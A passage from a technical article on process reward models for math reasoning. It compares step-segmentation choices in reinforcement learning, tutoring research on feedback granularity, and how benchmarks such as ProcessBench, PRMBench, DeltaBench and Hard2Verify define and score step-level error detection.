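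where R is the outcome reward, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, apart from a length penalty. The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a group where half the answers are right, a wrong solution's segment with a score of 0.9 gets 1.38 − 1 = 0.38, and one with a score of 0.2 gets −1.04 − 1 = −2.04. Good reasoning can thus earn credit in a failed solution.

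| Method | MATH500, 1.5B solver (%) | MATH500, 7B solver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| GRPO plus average PRM score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |

PRPO beat GRPO by 16 and 11 problems out of 500, but beat PURE by only 1 and 3. These results are much stronger evidence for using a PRM than for any particular way of assigning its scores.

The choice of cuts seemed to matter a lot. The smaller solver scored 49.8% untrained, but 29.8% after training with segments of equal length and 2.4% with random cuts, so training must have broken down in both cases. Ding and colleagues suggest that badly placed segments mix right and wrong reasoning. Guo and colleagues used fixed-length segments in their trees and training did not break down, probably because they measured success probability instead of asking a PRM to judge fragments. The PRM in *PRPO* had learned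 from steps separated by blank lines, but Ding and colleagues did not test cuts there. The experiment therefore shows that badly placed cuts can make training fail, but not that cutting at entropy peaks is better than cutting at blank lines, the simplest rule.

### What human learners gain from finer feedback

Researchers on computer tutoring have also compared units of feedback. Kurt VanLehn (2011) reviewed their experiments in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*. Some systems respond only to a student's final answer. Step-based systems give feedback and hints on each line that a student would normally write, and sub-step systems also discuss the reasoning between the lines. The table gives each kind of tutoring's average benefit over learning the same material without a tutor, in standard deviations of the test scores:

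| Tutoring | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Computer, by answer | 0.31 |
| Computer, by step | 0.76 |
| Computer, by sub-step | 0.40 |
| Human tutor | 0.79 |

The rows come from different studies with different students and subjects, so the lower figure for sub-step systems doesn't mean that finer feedback did harm. In direct comparisons, sub-step tutoring had a small average advantage of 0.16 over step-based tutoring, but none of the individual differences was statistically reliable. Human tutors, who can discuss reasoning in as much detail as they like, did only slightly better than step-based systems. Learning improved when feedback was given on steps instead of just answers, but improved little more when feedback was finer than that.

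Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern. Segments of two and five uncertain tokens gave nearly the same result, and segments of 100 did much worse. But the causes may differ. A student who hears that a line is wrong can reread it, find the mistake and correct only that. In most of the training methods above, a bad score lowers the probability of everything in the step, including the correct parts, so a model may gain more from finer steps than a student does. Students in step-based systems also get hints, so the 0.76 isn't the effect of right-or-wrong feedback alone.

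Models have an advantage over students in learning from coarse feedback because they can attempt a problem many times. Over enough attempts, a bad step shows up in more failures than successes, even if the only feedback is on the answer, as DeepSeek's results suggest. A student who solves a few dozen problems in a course makes too few attempts to learn from this pattern.

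## Testing whether a judge of steps is accurate

Anyone who uses step scores assumes that most of them are right. To check this, researchers give a judge solutions in which people have marked the first error, and count how often the judge picks the same step. The judge can be a PRM or a *critic*, a general language model prompted to review the solution.

A critic usually names the faulty step directly, but a PRM scores every step, so the tester needs a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error and treats a solution without such a step as correct.

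### How the number of steps changes the score

Gadetsky and colleagues treat judging a solution with K steps as a choice among K + 1 answers, one for each step and one for "no error". A random guess is therefore right 17% of the time with five steps and 6% of the time with sixteen.

The usual measure combines two accuracies. If a is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions it accepts, then

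F1 = 2ab/(a + b).

False alarms make the number of steps matter even more than guessing does. Suppose a judge accepts 97% of correct steps and rejects 80% of wrong ones, with each judgment independent of the others, and the error comes just after the 60% mark of a solution. The judge can locate the error only if it accepts every earlier step.

| | 5 steps (%) | 16 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 17 | 6 |
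| Errors located (a) | 73 | 61 |
| Correct solutions accepted (b) | 86 | 61 |
| F1 | 79 | 61 |

The judge is equally accurate on single steps in both columns, but its F1 differs by 18 points. In practice small steps may be easier to judge, which would reduce the difference. Still, scores from tests with different step sizes aren't directly comparable.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models. Of these, 400 answer grade-school problems from GSM8K. The other 3,000 answer competition and olympiad problems, with 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

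Because the models used blank lines inconsistently, ProcessBench replaced all line breaks with spaces and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model divide the text into paragraphs again. The Qwen model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and ProcessBench removed those whose final answer changed. Each step in the test is therefore one of the Qwen model's paragraphs, so a PRM trained on single lines has to judge larger units.

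Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error, using a reference solution. Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. Of the solutions kept, the first three experts all agreed on 95.9% of the correct ones from GSM8K, but on only 47.8% of the faulty ones from Omni-MATH.

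The team discarded about 30% of solutions this way, so the benchmark lacks many of the hardest cases to judge. In some of these cases, the experts may have agreed on what went wrong but disagreed on which step contained the error, for example the line that makes an assumption or the line that uses it. Coarser steps might have put both lines in one paragraph, in which case the team would have kept the solution.

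A test of steps is needed because a solution can reach the right answer and still contain an error. Among solutions with right answers, the experts found an error in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) contains one of the latest comparisons. Its model, also called GPRM, judges each step using the later steps of the solution and its own earlier verdicts. The table gives F1 scores, including one for a random guess based on the average number of steps.

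| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 5.2 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 | |
| Random guess | 16 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| PRM from MATH-SHEPHERD | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, has the highest score. The comparison represents specialized PRMs fairly, but it includes none of the leading general models of 2026, so it gives little evidence of how well the best current models find errors. The longer solutions to harder problems can explain only part of the decline from left to right, since the scores of o1-mini and GPRM drop far less than those of the other two judges on the same steps.

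### Three other benchmarks

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert particular types of errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. For one further category, they collected several correct solutions to the same problem. The 6,216 cases average 13.4 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, and judges have to label every step. The score combines F1 on correct steps with F1 on wrong ones. Random guessing scores 50, GPRM scored 74.6, and people scored 83.8.

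PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 50.4 in the redundancy category, about the same as random guessing, whereas people scored 80.2. But PRMs usually learn from labels that mark harmless repetition as acceptable, so the low score may only reflect a different definition of an error.

Song and colleagues also found almost no relation between PRMBench scores and success in best-of-8. The PRM from MATH-SHEPHERD scored 47.0 on PRMBench but chose right answers slightly more often than a Qwen PRM that scored 65.5. They conclude that a PRM can choose well among solutions and still miss faulty steps. However, the seven PRMs they compared were within 2.4 percentage points of each other in best-of-8, so chance could have determined much of that ranking.

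Long solutions need larger units. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DeltaBench, which has 1,236 solutions by reasoning models in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They first split the text at blank lines, but found this gave annotators too many steps, many of them tiny or unimportant. They then used GPT-4 to group neighbouring steps into sections, each covering one subtask. Solutions average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, or about 276 tokens per section.

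In DeltaBench, judges have to find all the wrong sections of a solution. The best critic, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F1 of 40.8, and the best PRM, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, reached 29.2. DeltaBench also measures how many of the wrong sections are among the k sections a judge scores lowest. With k = 5, that PRM found 83% of the wrong sections that five picks could include. Five random picks from 16 sections would include a single wrong one 31% of the time. Dividing the same solution into 32 sections, still with one wrong, would halve that chance, so this measure also depends on step size.

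Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad proofs from Pandit and colleagues, averages 9.3 steps per solution. It uses the same solutions for three tasks: judging the whole solution, judging each step and finding the first error. The table gives F1 scores, computed from the accuracies on correct and faulty items.

| Judge | Whole solution | Each step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50 | 50 | About 10 |
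| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion parameters | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |

The Qwen PRM, which had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 on the task with nine or ten possible answers. That is poor but much better than chance, since a random choice would score about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe the 37.3 as far below random guessing because they take 50 as the random score for all three tasks, which is right only for yes-or-no verdicts. The PRM's low score for single steps comes mainly from accepting wrong steps, of which it rejected only 22%.

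A critic's measured accuracy also depends on the form of its answer. When the team had critics judge every step and took the first rejected step as the error, Gemini's F1 for the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but the score for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

The four benchmarks define a step as follows:

| Benchmark | Step | Average number | Judge must find |
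|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Paragraph marked by a Qwen model | 7.1 | First error |
| PRMBench | Step from PRM800K, possibly edited by GPT-4o | 13.4 | Every wrong step |
| DeltaBench | Section covering one subtask | 16 | Every wrong section |
| Hard2Verify | Passage tagged by the model that wrote it | 9.3 | Every wrong step, or the first |

### Scoring the same solutions with different cuts

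Comparing benchmarks cannot isolate the effect of step size, because their problems, solutions and labelling rules differ too. A builder can isolate it by keeping the solutions and the judge fixed and changing only the boundaries:

1. Take solutions in which people have marked the first error, using the finest steps available.
2. Make one or two coarser versions by merging neighbouring steps, without changing the words.
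3. Run the judge on each version and compare the places where it locates the error.
4. Rank several solutions to each problem under each version, and count how often the top choice changes and how often it is right.

The 16-step solution for 20!, with its error in step 3, shows how to read the results. The judge's answers are invented.

| Cut | Units | Unit with the error | Judge's answer | Random guess (%) |
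|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 16 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Pairs | 8 | 2 (steps 3–4) | 2 (steps 3–4) | 11 |
| Groups of four | 4 | 1 (steps 1–4) | 2 (steps 5–8) | 20 |

The first two answers locate the error in the same place, although the numbers differ. With groups of four, the judge misses the error, perhaps because its group also contains three acceptable steps. To compare accuracy fairly, the builder should first convert all answers to the coarsest units, so that "step 3" counts as "group 1". Otherwise, guessing alone gives the coarse version an advantage.

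Critics can give different answers when they judge the same text twice, so a builder should also repeat the test without moving the boundaries. Only changes larger than those seen in this repeat are due to moving the boundaries. The same caution applies if a language model chooses the boundaries, because *Reasoning Jury* warns that such a model may divide the same text differently on each attempt.

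DeltaBench would suit this test well. Its annotators marked the sections that contain errors and the blank-line step where each error begins, so it already has labels at two step sizes.

Published studies cover parts of the test. The AdaptiveStep experiments moved the scoring positions of finished PRMs and found little change in best-of-N, but did not measure where the PRMs located errors. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests error location by scoring grade-school solutions with inserted errors, either at every token or at longer intervals, and placing the error at the sharpest drop in the score. But the token-level scores come from a reward model made for that purpose, so the comparison changes both the judge and the units.

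Two papers on grading proofs also vary the units being judged. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares a critic that judges the original Hard2Verify steps with a method that rewrites the proof before judging it, which changes the wording as well as the step boundaries. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) includes a version of its grader that works through small steps without tracking which results each step depends on. This separates the benefit of reading in small pieces from the benefit of tracking dependencies, but it does not show whether the grader would find the same errors in larger pieces.

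*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) varied how solutions were split into steps during training rather than testing. Splitting at blank lines gave about 16 steps per solution for one model but as many as 447 for models that reason at length. The team merged short neighbouring steps until at most 150, 100 or 50 remained, tried each limit in a brief training run and chose 50. A builder could compare a judge's accuracy at a few limits without any training runs.

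### Whether a skipped step is an error

The human solution for 20! states without a reason that 20! has four factors of 5. The claim is true, but a test needs a rule for whether a missing justification counts as an error, and benchmarks differ on this. In ProcessBench, it is an error if it affects the validity of the solution, and annotators otherwise rely on their own expertise. In some of the errors inserted in PRMBench, a necessary premise or condition is missing.

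Automatic graders also differ. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) judges a step by whether it can be derived from the problem and the earlier steps, so a true claim can pass even if the solution omits its derivation. The small-step grader in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* labels each step verified, open or flawed. A step stays open if the grader can't establish that the argument for it is complete.

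Formal proof checkers are the strictest judges of steps. A program such as Lean accepts a step only if the user or the software supplies every inference, so it rejects true claims with gaps in their proofs as well as false ones. Whether a step has a gap therefore depends on what the software can fill in. Lean can confirm 200,000 = 2⁶·5⁵ by calculation, with no working from the user, but a claim that any mathematician finds obvious may need several lines of proof.

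| Rule | "20! has four 5s", with no reason given |
|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Wrong only if the missing reason affects validity |
| Hard2Verify | Correct if the annotator can confirm it |
| *Right Is Not Enough* | Correct if it follows from what came before |
| Verified, open or flawed | Open unless the grader finds the argument complete |
| INSAIT's guide for human graders | Small penalty or incorrect, depending on what is missing |
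| Lean | Rejected unless the software can fill the gap |

Formal checkers can also supply training labels. According to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, a method called FOVER uses formal tools to label errors in individual steps automatically. But an ordinary written solution first has to be translated into a formal language, and the checker may then reject a correct step because the translation is wrong.

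Existing judges sometimes accept flawed steps and sometimes reject sound ones. One model that Pandit and colleagues examined accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only a single input. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a judge treats a matter of style as an error in reasoning. It also shows that changing a judge's internal state just before its verdict can make the judge stricter or more lenient. Two judges that are equally good at mathematics may therefore get different scores because one requires more explanation.

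Step boundaries affect these verdicts too. Suppose a solution has the sentence "20! has four 5s", followed by "because no number up to 20 is a multiple of 25". If both sentences are in one step, the judge sees the claim with most of its justification, but if they are split into two steps, the claim has no written support when the judge reaches it. *Right Is Not Enough* shows its judge the later steps but has it base the verdict only on what came before, so a reason given in the next step cannot count. GPRM can take later steps into account and may be more likely to accept the claim.

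Expert solutions leave out a lot on purpose, so a single "wrong" label doesn't distinguish false steps from unexplained ones. With three labels, as in the grader that leaves steps open, a builder could score the judge twice, once counting open steps as errors and once accepting them. If the score is much lower when open steps count as errors, the judge is probably good at finding false statements but poor at noticing missing reasons.
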